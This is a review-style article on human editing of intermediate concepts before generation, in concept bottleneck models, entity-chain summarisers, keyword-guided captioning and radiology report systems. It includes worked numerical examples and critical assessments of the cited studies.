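# Human Correction of a Model's Intermediate Concepts Before It Generates Its Output

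## What it means to correct a model before it produces its output

Most AI systems go from input to output, such as from an X-ray to a diagnosis or written report, in one opaque pass. Some systems work in two stages. The first predicts something a person can read, such as a list of findings, keywords or checklist answers, and the second uses that list to produce the final text, image or decision. A person can read the list and change an item before the second stage runs.

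Researchers call the readable items concepts, which are properties that a person can name and check, such as "pleural effusion present" (fluid around the lung) or "red wing". The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, whose second stage is meant to receive only the concepts. The arrangement also appears under other names. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, point to "typed decision models", in which a language model answers a fixed set of questions and a rule turns the answers into an action, such as allowing or blocking a software agent's next step. The questions are the concepts, and anyone who can change an answer can change the action.

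### One edit, step by step

Let x be the input, c the true concepts and y the true output. The first stage, g, predicts the concepts ĉ = g(x), and the second stage, f, produces the output ŷ = f(ĉ). In an intervention, a person replaces one or more entries of ĉ and runs f again. The first stage does not run again and no weights change. The edit therefore fixes only this case, and the model will make the same mistake on the next similar input.

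Take an invented chest X-ray system with three findings, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For one patient the first stage gives effusion 0.9, enlarged heart 0.2 and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) 0.1. The second stage adds the findings up with fixed weights:

score = −2 + 1.5 × effusion + 2 × enlarged heart − 1 × consolidation

The system then converts the score into a probability of heart failure with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Here the score is −2 + 1.35 + 0.4 − 0.1 = −0.35, which gives a probability of 41%. The system mentions heart failure in its report only if the probability exceeds 50%, so the draft describes an effusion but gives no cause.

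A radiologist sees on the film that the heart is plainly enlarged and sets that entry to 1. The score becomes −2 + 1.35 + 2 − 0.1 = 1.25, the probability rises to 78%, and the report now names heart failure without her typing any of it. She can also tell from the weights, before making any edits, which ones would change the score most. Raising the heart entry from 0.2 to 1 adds 1.6 to the score, while lowering consolidation from 0.1 to 0 would have added 0.1 and moved the original probability from 41% to 44%.

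*CBM-RAG* (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system much like this. It scores clinical concepts in a chest X-ray, uses the scores to classify the image as pneumonia, COVID-19 or normal, and shows the concepts in an editable list, with the most influential at the top. The user adjusts the scores and then asks for a report, which a group of language-model agents writes using retrieved medical documents. The developers had not yet run a formal usability study in a clinic.

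### Correction, steering and veto

The radiologist made a correction when she set an item to what she believed was true of the film. People can use the same mechanism to steer or to veto. In steering, a person sets an item to what they want in the output, whether or not the prediction was wrong. For example, a lecturer who needs a practice report about consolidation can set that entry to 1 on a film that shows none. The probability of heart failure then falls from the original 41% to 22%, and the report is deliberately false of the patient. In a veto, a person deletes or switches off an item so that it does not shape the output. If the radiologist knows that the effusion is left over from last week's surgery and should not count towards heart failure, she can set it to 0, which lowers the original 41% to 15%.

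Corrections, steering and vetoes use the same arithmetic but have different tests of success. A correction works if the output moves closer to the truth, steering works if the output expresses what the person asked for, and a veto works if the deleted item leaves no trace. Vetoes are harder to build than they look, because 0 in the example means "no effusion", which is a claim about the patient. A report generator that receives it may well write that the pleural spaces are clear, when the radiologist wanted the report not to mention them. This problem disappears when the vetoed item was simply wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example in which the user fixes a wrong prediction by setting one mistaken concept to 0, which is both a veto and a correction.

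Terminology is inconsistent across papers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines steering as control over a model's output without prompts, and divides it into amplifying a concept and suppressing one. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) counts both a prompt placed before the input and a change to the model's internal activations as forms of steering. Skirzyński and colleagues call correction "confirmation" and use "manipulation" to mean altering the input x itself, for instance by digitally enhancing the dots in a photograph of skin until the detector registers them.

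### Prompting and post-editing as alternatives

The more familiar ways to fix an output someone dislikes are to rewrite the prompt, which changes the input and reruns the whole system, and to edit the finished output without rerunning anything.

A new prompt is quick to write, but it may change everything in the output, so somebody has to reread it all. In *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026), where the task was to fix security flaws in generated programs, asking a model again changed a median of 113 tokens (word fragments) on one benchmark and 99 on another. A method that edits the flagged region during generation changed 12 and 32. An automatic analyser picked those regions, and program code is not a list of concepts, so the numbers measure the collateral change from asking again but not how well concept edits work. However, in the comparison in *Psychological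 Steering in LLMs* (2025), a prompt with a few examples won more open-ended evaluations than either fine-tuning or direct edits to the model's activations. For someone who wants a whole text to sound warmer, a prompt is probably the better tool.

Post-editing gives the person the final say, but they have to read the whole draft and find every sentence that depends on the mistake. In the invented example, those are the line on heart size, the line on heart failure and perhaps a recommendation further down. Cheng, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Design Space of Human-AI Interaction in Text Summarization*, interviewed 16 people who had tried mock-ups of five ways to work with a text generator. Participants liked setting preferences in advance because it took little effort, though one objected that at the final stage "you're stuck with it". They valued the freedom of post-editing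 but disagreed about whether it saved time. An interface that regenerated the rest of the text after each edit worried them most, since changing one word might change everything else. Researchers wrote the "AI" text for these mock-ups, so the interviews record expectations more than experience. The worry still applies directly to concept editing, where one correction is meant to change all the text that depends on it.

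*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* examines radiologists who check and edit AI drafts. According to Physics World, the drafts cut mean documentation time from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds across 23,960 radiographs. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, cites a study in which reading time for chest films fell by a larger proportion, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. That study's corresponding author had an employment relationship with the model's developer.

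*Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement of item-by-item correction. Eight readers, from medical students to residents, each reported 35 chest radiographs in three ways. Each radiograph took 88 seconds with free text, 37 with an empty checklist, and 25 with a checklist that an AI model had already filled in, so most of the time saved came from the checklist and not from the AI. Agreement with a panel of six experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.58, 0.60 and 0.71 respectively. The AI model alone scored 0.81, so the readers' changes to its checklist, on balance, reduced agreement with the experts. In this study the checklist was the final report, and nothing further was generated from it.

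### Whether the final stage also sees the input

In the invented example, f receives only three numbers, so the output must change if the radiologist changes a number with nonzero weight. A designer could also give f the X-ray, which might make the system more accurate. But whatever in the X-ray led the first stage to score the heart at 0.2 would then reach f directly and work against her edit.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) explains that if a model predicts the concepts and the output side by side from the same input, editing the concepts does not change the output. If the output depends on both the concepts and the input, an edit has some effect, but it can't cleanly target a single concept, because the direct path from input to output may also carry information about that concept. Any path that bypasses the editable concepts is a residual channel.

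Designers keep building residual channels because concept lists are rarely complete. Skirzyński and colleagues show the effect of a gap with pictures of invented robots, which a model must sort into two types by their body parts. An ordinary black-box network reached 88% accuracy. A concept bottleneck model with the right seven concepts rose from 84.5% to 92.0% once every uncertain concept was set to its true value. With the kind of list annotators would compile from a limited sample, it rose from 77.6% to only 85.7%. Two robots in five had a foot shape that this list did not cover, and correcting the listed concepts could not add that information. A residual channel could in principle supply it, although none of the three designs with such a channel beat the black box in that test either.

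The extra information can also pass through the concept representations themselves. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes concept embedding models, which represent each concept by two learned vectors, one for presence and one for absence, and so convey more than a yes or no. Even a single concept score, such as 0.2, can leak information about the image beyond the concept itself. Models with this extra information can still respond to corrections. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a model with a residual pathway that responded to corrections on every dataset tried, and more strongly when its training included simulated interventions. But *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) proves that correcting a concept to its true value can increase the error when the residual is left unchanged.

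### The founding experiment

*Visual Recognition with Humans in the Loop* (2010) combined an image classifier with a game of twenty questions, in which a user's answers helped identify a bird's species, and it allowed for wrong answers. Classifiers that used human-specified concepts as an intermediate step also existed by then, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues brought these concepts back inside a deep network. They resized one layer to have one unit per concept and added a training penalty for differences between each unit's output and its concept's label.

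"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested this on two prediction tasks, neither of which involved generating text. One used 36,369 observations of knees from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American cohort study. The model predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The other task used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The paper compared three ways of training the two stages, with an ordinary network as the control. The errors before any correction were as follows, measured as root-mean-square error (RMSE) for the knees and as the share of species predicted wrongly for the birds.

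| Training | How the final stage learns | Knee RMSE | Bird error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | From the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | From the predictions of a finished first stage | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Together with the first stage; a weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

So the bottleneck cost nothing on knees and something on birds.

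In the correction tests, an oracle (a program that looks up the dataset's labels) rather than a person replaced predicted concepts with true ones, and the final stage ran again. In the knee task, the researchers fixed the order of correction beforehand, starting with the concept that had helped most on held-out data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In the bird task, they corrected concepts in groups, so that one query covered all the concepts about wing colour, for example, and they chose the groups at random. Accuracy also improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

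The effect of correction depended on how the model was trained. On the knee task, the independently trained model gave slightly worse grades than the others before correction, but the best grades once all ten concepts were set to their true values. This makes sense because its final stage had learned from true concepts, which corrections supply, while the final stages of the other two had learned from predictions. With joint training and λ at 0.01 on the same task, the concept layer drifted away from the real concepts, and putting in true values slightly increased the error. Koh and colleagues also found, but could not explain, that correction on the knee task helped less with a simpler, linear final stage, although its accuracy beforehand was about the same.

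These results are a best case. The bird labels describe species, not individual birds (if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having them), so each correction gives the model a fact about the correct species. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic. In the knee data, radiologists use the same findings to assign the severity grade, so correcting a finding gives the model part of the basis for the grade. Researchers have still kept using this set-up. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found the bird dataset in 72 of them, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still simulates its user by copying in the true labels.

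### Improvement and control

One promised benefit of the design is that replacing wrong concepts with right ones improves the output. This improvement is the accuracy of f on the edited concepts minus its accuracy on ĉ. Skirzyński and colleagues argue for a harder comparison, in which the corrected model has to beat a black box that receives no corrections. By that measure, corrections to the bird models of 2020 first had to close the gap to the black box's 17.5% before they counted as an improvement. Where the aim is to automate routine work, Skirzyński and colleagues also account for human effort by taking the share of cases the model handles and subtracting the average share of concepts that a person had to check.

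Correction should also give control, meaning that the output changes as the edit implies, whether or not the edit is right. Testing this requires both correct and incorrect edits. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) argues that a model that bypasses its bottleneck should react weakly to both, and finds that models with sounder concept representations gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) tests a video classifier with both destructive edits, which zero the most influential concepts, and corrective ones. Manually changing at most four concepts across a whole video repaired 80% and 83% of errors on two datasets, compared with 20% and 30% when the changes covered only selected moments. The test used 30 misclassified videos in which the right answer was already among the model's top five, so these errors were easier to repair.

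Corrections can improve a model's output without giving the editor control over it, and the reverse is also possible. Average accuracy may rise while a vetoed finding still shapes the report through a residual channel, and a model that follows every edit exactly will get worse if the editor is careless. Koh and colleagues measured improvement, using true concept values as the corrections. Improvement may be enough for a radiologist who wants a better report, but someone who has to keep a particular item out of the output needs control.

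## Editing keywords, entities and findings before text is written

A text generator does not need the special layer that the concept bottleneck models of 2020 needed to hold their concepts, because it can write its concepts as text. The model first writes a short plan, such as a list of names or keywords, and then generates the full text conditioned on that plan. A person can intervene by editing part of the plan and letting the model continue from the edited version.

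### Training a model to write its plan first

Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, built a summariser of this kind using a method called FROST. Its plan is an entity chain, which lists the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, in order. A tagger extracts the names from each human-written reference summary and pattern matching extracts the dates and numbers, so nobody has to write the chains for training. Each chain goes in front of its summary, and the model learns to read a document and produce both as one string, with a marker at the start of each part.

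Let d be the document, c the chain and s the summary. The model learns p(c | d), the probability of a chain given the document, and p(s | c, d), the probability of a summary given both. If someone replaces c with an edited chain c′, the model generates the summary from p(s | c′, d). The summary still depends directly on d, so the whole document acts as a residual channel. The software also doesn't force the summary to follow the chain. Narayan and colleagues write only that they hope it will, because in training every chain came from the summary that followed it.

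They also tried planning one sentence at a time, but planning the whole summary first gave better summaries of news articles. Planning first also suits an editor, who can see the complete plan before any text exists. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022) uses question-answer pairs as plans, which specify both what the text should mention and what it should say about it. In this case, however, the version that planned and wrote one sentence at a time stayed closest to its sources. *Text-Blueprint* (2023) turns the method into a web page where users can rewrite the pairs, or change their number to make the summary longer or shorter.

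### What happens when an item changes

Narayan and colleagues show several edits on XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. For an article about the oil industry, FROST's own chain was "Browne, BP", and its summary said that Lord Browne, the former boss of BP, had warned that rising costs could put oil companies out of business. Swapping the two names only changed their order in the sentence. Adding "BBC" at the front produced a sentence that opened with a BBC interview and also changed the wording of the warning. Replacing the whole chain with "Brent Crude, Unions" produced a sentence about falling oil prices, attributed to the former chief executive of "the Unions", an employer the model invented to fit in the new word.

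Deletion can have side effects too. For an article about a football transfer, the chain was "Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two", and in the summary, Walsall signed the Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal. The article contains neither "Liam" nor "two". With both deleted, the new summary was that Walsall signed "Leahy" on a free transfer. This removed the wrong first name (he is Luke), but the free transfer appears in neither the earlier summary nor the reference. The model seems to have added it to fill the gap, and a chain of names and numbers has no entry that could have prevented this. Deleting "two" also removed a correct detail, because the contract is for two years in the reference summary.

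### Drop-prompt

A program, not a person, made those deletions. In the step that Narayan and colleagues call drop-prompt, the program compares the predicted chain with the source document and deletes every entity, or part of one, that does not occur there. The model then writes a new summary from the remaining chain. The program only checks whether strings occur in the document and cannot tell whether they are factually correct.

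They tested this on two groups of articles. In the easier group of 3,500, the article contains every entity in the reference summary. In the harder group of 7,800, at least one entity in the reference summary is missing from the article. They also trained a second model on only the 62,700 of 204,000 training examples whose article contained all the entities in the reference summary. The table gives scores before and after drop-prompt. Entity precision is the share of a summary's entities that occur in the article. The entailment score is a classifier's estimate of how well the article and summary agree. For the last column, people rated summaries of 50 articles per group from 1 (fully unfaithful to the article) to 5 (fully faithful).

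| Training data | Test articles | Entity precision | Entailment | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Easier | 0.751 → 0.943 | 0.589 → 0.650 | 4.13 → 4.09 |
| All | Harder | 0.357 → 0.746 | 0.371 → 0.441 | 3.31 → 3.53 |
| Filtered | Easier | 0.806 → 0.943 | 0.502 → 0.533 | 4.19 → 4.41 |
| Filtered | Harder | 0.491 → 0.826 | 0.465 → 0.453 | 3.55 → 3.85 |

Entity precision rises most, but this was almost inevitable because the filter removes exactly the items that the measure penalises. The human ratings are better evidence. They rise by 0.2 to 0.3 points in three comparisons and fall slightly in the fourth, although the paper's text reports better ratings in all of them. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The model with both filtered training and drop-prompt did beat most of the other systems on the harder articles, but it did not beat the same model without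 drop-prompt.

The filter also removed correct information. For the model trained on all the data, the match between the summary's entities and the reference's fell from 52.1 to 33.7 (out of 100) on the harder articles. The filter can only delete, but a person who knew the story could have kept the two-year contract and changed "Liam" to "Luke".

The precision figures give a rough idea of how well a deletion holds. After filtering, every entity in the chain occurs in the article, so an unsupported entity in the summary must have come from outside the plan. On the harder articles such entities made up about a quarter of the total with full training data, and 17% with filtered data. (The true shares are lower if the measure gives zero to summaries that contain no entities at all.)

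The model seems to follow additions more reliably. Narayan and colleagues gave it the reference summary's own chain, which is an oracle correction. On the harder articles, the entities in the output matched the chain with a score of 98.7 out of 100, even though these chains include names and numbers that the article lacks. So the model will write what the chain contains even if the document doesn't support it. That helps an editor who knows something the document leaves out, but a mistyped name will probably end up in the summary too.

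People have edited plans of this kind mostly in story writing. *Plan, Write, and Revise* (2019) let users change a story plan at any point and watch the later text change. In *DOC* (2022), people wrote a premise, spent up to five minutes editing an outline the model had drafted, and compared the stories DOC and an older system made from it. On every question, including which story better followed their intent and which system gave them more control, people preferred DOC in at least three quarters of the 20 runs. Both systems started from the same edited outline, so the preference for DOC reflects its more detailed planning and closer control during drafting, and the comparison does not measure how much the editing helped.

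### Anchor words for clinical reports

Fully automatic chest X-ray reports still contain errors and omissions, and *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026) concludes that a radiologist has to review them carefully. Biswal, Xiao and colleagues (2020) designed *CLARA* to let doctors step in earlier. A doctor supplies anchor words, such as "pleural effusion" for an X-ray or "seizure" for an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). A search engine finds sentences with those words in old reports, and a neural network rewrites them to fit the new image or recording. If the doctor supplies no anchor words, a classifier predicts them. The doctor can also type the first few words of a sentence and let the system finish it.

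Biswal and colleagues scored the results with CIDEr, which measures overlap with a reference report and gives more weight to unusual phrases. On X-rays, the score rose from 0.356 with one anchor word to 0.393 with five. On two EEG datasets, it rose from 0.443 to 0.482 and from 0.449 to 0.479. Supplying sentence openings raised the three scores to 0.425, 0.495 and 0.505.

All of these words were simulated clinician input. According to the paper's supplement, the developers could not train the system with clinicians present, so they fixed the anchor words in advance for each report. The X-ray words are labels from the CheXpert labeler, a program that extracts findings from report text. They probably came from the same reports that served as the answer key. If so, giving the system five words revealed more of the answer than giving it one.

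Comparing the classifier's anchor words with the predefined ones gives a fairer estimate of what correction adds. Using the predefined words raised CIDEr from 0.359 to 0.374 on X-rays, and from 0.419 to 0.443 and from 0.399 to 0.425 on the EEG datasets. When another classifier extracted the diagnoses from the X-ray reports, its accuracy rose from 87.1% to 89.4%. These gains are small for perfect corrections. Experts rated only the finished EEG reports and did not change any anchor words. They gave CLARA an average of 3.74 out of 5 and the best automatic competitor 2.52.

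### Keywords for image captions

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Human-In-The-Loop Image Captioning*, did have people type keywords. Their system guarantees that every keyword will appear in the caption. It stores the caption so far, which starts empty, and a list of keywords still to be added. At each step, the network receives the image, the caption and the list. It either adds a word to the caption or signals that the next keyword should be moved from the list into the caption. It cannot finish until the list is empty. With the keywords "dog" and "frisbee" (an invented example), it might write "a brown", add "dog", write "catching a" and add "frisbee".

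The training keywords came from reference texts. For everyday photographs, a program picked less common nouns and verbs out of the reference captions, and for medical images the dataset supplied keywords. The test keywords came from college students, who typed one to five words for each of 50 images in six categories. Three of the categories were medical, and the paper mentions no clinicians, so students apparently supplied those keywords too. The students were telling the model what to write about rather than correcting it, because this model does not predict keywords.

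With the students' keywords, captions had BLEU-4 scores of 0.238 to 0.275 on the photographs and 0.149 to 0.151 on the medical images. BLEU-4 is based on how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with reference captions. The paper also gives scores without keywords but does not name their metric. If they are also BLEU-4 scores, the keywords raised scores by about half on the photographs and by 17% to 30% on the medical images.

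Forcing the words in does not explain most of this gain. Constrained beam search, an older technique, also forces keywords into a sentence but does not let them influence the choice of the other words. It scored 0.168 on animal photographs. A system that uses the keywords as loose guidance, with no guarantee that they appear, scored 0.225. The new system guarantees that the keywords appear and also lets them guide the other words, and it scored 0.245. The comparison is rough because the underlying networks differ in other ways. Users chose the new system's captions over those of the loose-guidance system for 66% to 78% of the photographs.

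Zheng and colleagues also retrained the model on the captions generated from the students' keywords, so that the students' input would help with later images too. If the unlabelled scores are again BLEU-4, captions for new heart images improved from 0.129 to 0.152 without any keywords, while captions for animal photographs barely changed (0.160 and 0.157).

### Two recent pipelines

CBM-RAG, the chest X-ray system with the editable list of scores, joins a concept bottleneck to a separate text writer (Alam, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Interpretable Radiology Report Generation via Concept Bottlenecks using a Multi-Agentic RAG*). GPT-4 proposed 20 concepts for each of three diagnoses, and the system scores each concept by how closely its description matches the image. The system derives a diagnosis from these scores, and the diagnosis determines which of three software agents fetches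 medical documents. The writer agent receives both the documents and the concepts.

An edited score can therefore change the report directly, as a finding, or indirectly, by changing the diagnosis and therefore which documents are used. Those documents contain nothing about the image, but a text on pneumonia lists its usual signs, so a finding that the radiologist removed could return to the report.

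Alam and colleagues tested corrections, but only for their effect on the diagnosis. Correcting three or four concepts in misclassified images, starting with the most influential, markedly improved classification. They do not explain where the correct values came from. They tested the reports separately, by having five language models grade them against reference reports written by another model. The average grades ranged from 0.84 to 0.90. No one in either paper changed a concept and checked whether the written report changed to match.

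*Brain-CLIPLM* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) generates sentences from brain signals. Thirty people read sentences while EEG recorded their brain activity and an eye tracker recorded which word they were looking at. For each word, the first stage picks the closest match from a fixed list of 100 content words, then keeps the five matches with the highest confidence, in reading order. A language model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, writes a sentence from these five keywords, with five similar sentences from the reading material as a guide. An attempt succeeds if the true sentence is among the five closest to the model's sentence, out of 300 to 400 candidates.

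Yang and colleagues swapped whole lists of keywords, but nobody edited single keywords. The success rate was 12.3% with random keywords, 67.6% with the decoded ones and 91.2% with the true ones. The second stage clearly depends on its keywords, but this is weaker evidence for editing than it appears, because the pool of guide sentences includes the true sentence. With the right keywords, the system is partly searching a pool that contains the answer. Random keywords also did far better than guessing, which would succeed less than 2% of the time, and Yang and colleagues do not explain why.

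Three keywords gave 51.2%, five gave 67.6% and seven gave 62.3%. The drop at seven is probably because the sixth and seventh keywords are the model's less confident guesses, and wrong ones mislead the writer. Adding keywords had a different effect in CLARA, where every added word was right by construction. A person who knew the sentence could delete the wrong keywords, but Yang and colleagues did not try this.

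### Fixed lists, missing items and extra content

The five systems differ in what a person could change and in what else shapes the text.

| System | Editable items | Other inputs to the text |
|---|---|---|
| FROST (Narayan and colleagues) | Any names, dates and numbers | The source document |
| CLARA (Biswal and colleagues) | 13 X-ray terms or 9 EEG terms | The image or recording; sentences from old reports |
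| Captioning (Zheng and colleagues) | Any words | The image |
| CBM-RAG (Alam and colleagues) | Scores for a fixed set of concepts | Retrieved medical documents |
| Brain-CLIPLM (Yang and colleagues) | Words from a list of 100 | Five similar sentences |

A fixed list of keywords is easier to predict and to check. *Keyword-augmented and semi-automatic generation of FESS reports* (Kunz, Wildfeuer and colleagues, 2022) uses one for sinus surgery reports, with only 48 conventional reports available for training. In Brain-CLIPLM, keyword accuracy fell from 67.6% with 100 words on the list to 19.4% with 500. However, users can't enter anything that isn't on the list. One of Brain-CLIPLM's test sentences is about a man who won an astronomy medal in 1892, but the list excludes all numbers. The year can reach the output only through a retrieved sentence or a lucky guess, and a user who saw the wrong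 year would have no keyword to correct. Concept neurons, units inside a language model that each stand for one item on a fixed list, have the same limitation.

Free keywords avoid this but allow more errors. Zheng and colleagues warn that a wrong or irrelevant keyword can misguide their model, and suggest that the software should prompt the user to check doubtful ones. The problem is worse because their method guarantees that a keyword appears in the caption, even if it is wrong.

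The absence of a finding is harder to express in a keyword plan than in a list of scores. A score of 0 marks the finding as absent, but deleting the keyword "effusion" only tells the model not to mention it. A doctor can't use keywords to request the sentence "no effusion", which a clinical report often needs. The anchor words used by Biswal and colleagues set only the topic, and whether the report confirms or denies a finding depends on the retrieved sentence and the image. The researchers credit these words with making sure that reports cover findings such as pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air around the lung), but their sample X-ray reports mention both only to deny them. A doctor who added "pneumothorax" because she had seen one could get a report that rules it out. Question-answer pairs handle this better, because she can read and reverse an entry such as "Is there a pneumothorax?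 No".

In all five systems, the model that writes the text can add content that is not in the plan, and some of it is useful. In one CLARA sample, the rewriting network mentioned an earlier gallbladder operation, which no anchor word covers but the doctor's own report also notes. The free transfer in the football summary was another such addition. Language models sometimes ignore an edited structure entirely, so instructing the model to follow the plan may not be enough.

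*Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) limits how a language model can edit a draft report. The system starts with the draft and a record of questions and answers about the scan. The model can only replace a numbered sentence, delete it or insert text after it, and it must cite an entry in the record for each change. An answer about a finding can correct a sentence that contradicts it or add a finding that the draft missed, but an answer about a detail, such as size, cannot establish that the finding is there. Unedited sentences stay word for word the same. Software supplies the answers in this pipeline. If a radiologist changed an answer and reran the last step, she would have to reread only the sentences that had changed and any that should have changed but did not.

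## Building an editable concept layer into a language model

When a model writes its plan as text, editing the plan may not change the model's output. Another approach builds the concepts into the network's calculation of a score for each possible next word. A person then edits a number rather than text, and that number contributes to every word's score.

### What a person changes during generation

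An ordinary language model generates one token at a time. At each step, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A final layer converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, place two layers side by side between the hidden state and the final layer. The concept layer has one unit for each named concept, such as "sports news". The unsupervised layer has units without names, which carry everything else the model needs to write a sentence. If a holds the values of the concept units and u those of the unsupervised units, then

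logits = W_c × a + W_u × u

where W_c and W_u are tables of weights that the model learns in training. The unsupervised layer is a residual channel, and the designers add it on purpose, because no list of topics tells a model whether to write "the" or "a".

To steer the text, a person sets the values in a. The network would otherwise recompute them at every token, so the software has to hold the edit until the text is finished. In an invented example, a news model is choosing between "shares" and "match". The unsupervised layer gives "shares" a logit of 2 and "match" a logit of 1, and the sports unit is at 0, so "shares" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "match". The sports unit has a weight of 0.05 to "match" and 0 to "shares". Setting the unit to 100 adds 5 to the logit of "match", making "match" e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "shares".

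While a stays fixed, W_c × a is the same at every position in the text, so the edit gives each word in the vocabulary a constant bonus or penalty. The model writes sports stories because sports words get the bonus, and because the network reads what it has already written and continues on the same topic. This is a reasonable way to choose a topic but, like a keyword, a poor way to request "no effusion", because a bonus for the word "effusion" makes both denials and diagnoses of effusion more likely.

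### Where the concept labels come from

The concept units need labelled examples to learn from. For their text generator, Sun and colleagues used the categories of four public datasets as the concepts. SST2 (sentences from film reviews) and Yelp reviews are each divided into positive and negative, AGnews has four news topics, and DBpedia has 14 kinds of encyclopedia entry, such as company, plant and album. Each model therefore had 2, 4 or 14 concepts that a person could edit.

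They used a much finer list of concepts for a companion model that classifies text, and they write that the same procedure would work for generation. ChatGPT listed features typical of each category, such as "overpriced" for bad Yelp reviews, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. A sentence-embedding model, which turns texts into vectors that are close together when their meanings are similar, then scored every concept against every training text. The scoring took about 1.6 hours on each of the two largest datasets, while having a language model label only 1,000 texts took up to 8.8 hours.

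The software then set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different category from the text. This raised accuracy by 3.5% on average, to roughly the level of an ordinary classifier. However, it also made the concept labels depend on the category the model was meant to predict. If a customer loved the food but complained about the bill, the review scores zero for "overpriced" because it is positive overall. This matters to anyone who later reads and corrects that unit, because it learned partly from the star rating and not only from what customers wrote about prices.

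### Keeping concepts out of the unsupervised layer

The generator's training minimises the sum of five terms. These include a concept loss, which penalises differences between the concept units' values and their labels, and a token loss, the usual penalty for poor next-token predictions. Another term penalises large weights between concept units and words, so that each concept connects strongly to only a few words.

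With these three terms alone, the model could generate text using only the unsupervised layer, and edits to the concept units would have no effect. The other two terms are meant to prevent this. The detection loss trains a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer's values, while the negative-entropy loss trains that layer to make the prediction uninformative. The negative-entropy loss is the sum of p × log p over the concepts, where p is the probability the classifier gives each concept, and it is lowest when all the probabilities are equal. The developers train the classifier and the layer at the same time, then discard the classifier.

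A linear classifier can find only information that a weighted sum can pick out. This limitation matters less than it might seem, because the final layer that scores the words also uses weighted sums.

### Steering success and fluency

In the main test, Sun and colleagues set the unit for the target category to 100 and all the others to 0, and the model wrote 100-token samples without a prompt. A separate classifier then judged whether each sample belonged to the target category. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model, here Llama3-8B, assigns the text a lower probability. The table compares an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B with concept models built on it, trained with and without the contest. The chance figures assume that every category is equally likely.

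| Dataset | Chance | Steering success, without → with contest | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, without → with contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 50% | 57% → 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 → 116.2 |
| Yelp | 50% | 69% → 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 → 13.0 |
| AGnews | 25% | 52% → 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 → 18.3 |
| DBpedia | 7% | 21% → 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 → 37.6 |

The contest clearly matters. Sun and colleagues describe steering without it as close to random. That is a fair description for the film reviews, but not for the encyclopedia entries, where the 21% result is three times chance.

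They also consider the full model's perplexity similar to the ordinary model's, because broken text can reach about 500. That is a generous reading, since perplexity doubles on Yelp and rises by almost half on AGnews. Most of that increase comes from the concept layer itself rather than the contest, but on SST2 the contest causes the increase.

The results also depend on the underlying model. On AGnews, steering succeeded 90% of the time with Llama2-13B but only 62% with Mistral-7B. With Llama2-13B, perplexity was higher than the ordinary model's on all four datasets, and on SST2 it was two and a half times as high.

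Sun and colleagues did not compare their units with prompting, the obvious alternative. Their results mark the ordinary model as having no steerability, but anyone can try to steer it by starting its text with "Sports news:". The test shows that the units work, but not whether they work better than a short prompt like this.

### Toxic replies and a deleted complaint

Sun and colleagues also trained a chatbot with four concept units. Two detect whether the user's query is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of test queries correctly, and its replies matched the setting of the reply units 91.37% of the time.

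Neither figure has a baseline for comparison, such as an ordinary toxicity classifier, the number of toxic replies when nobody touches the units, or a chatbot simply instructed to stay polite. If most replies would have been benign anyway, the edit may have removed little toxicity despite its 91% success rate. The design also uses different units to show how the chatbot has judged a question and to steer its reply. A moderator who sees that the chatbot has mistaken an innocent question for a harmful one therefore cannot count on fixing the reply by correcting that judgment, because other units are meant to steer the reply. Someone who wants toxic replies can also use the same steering units to produce them.

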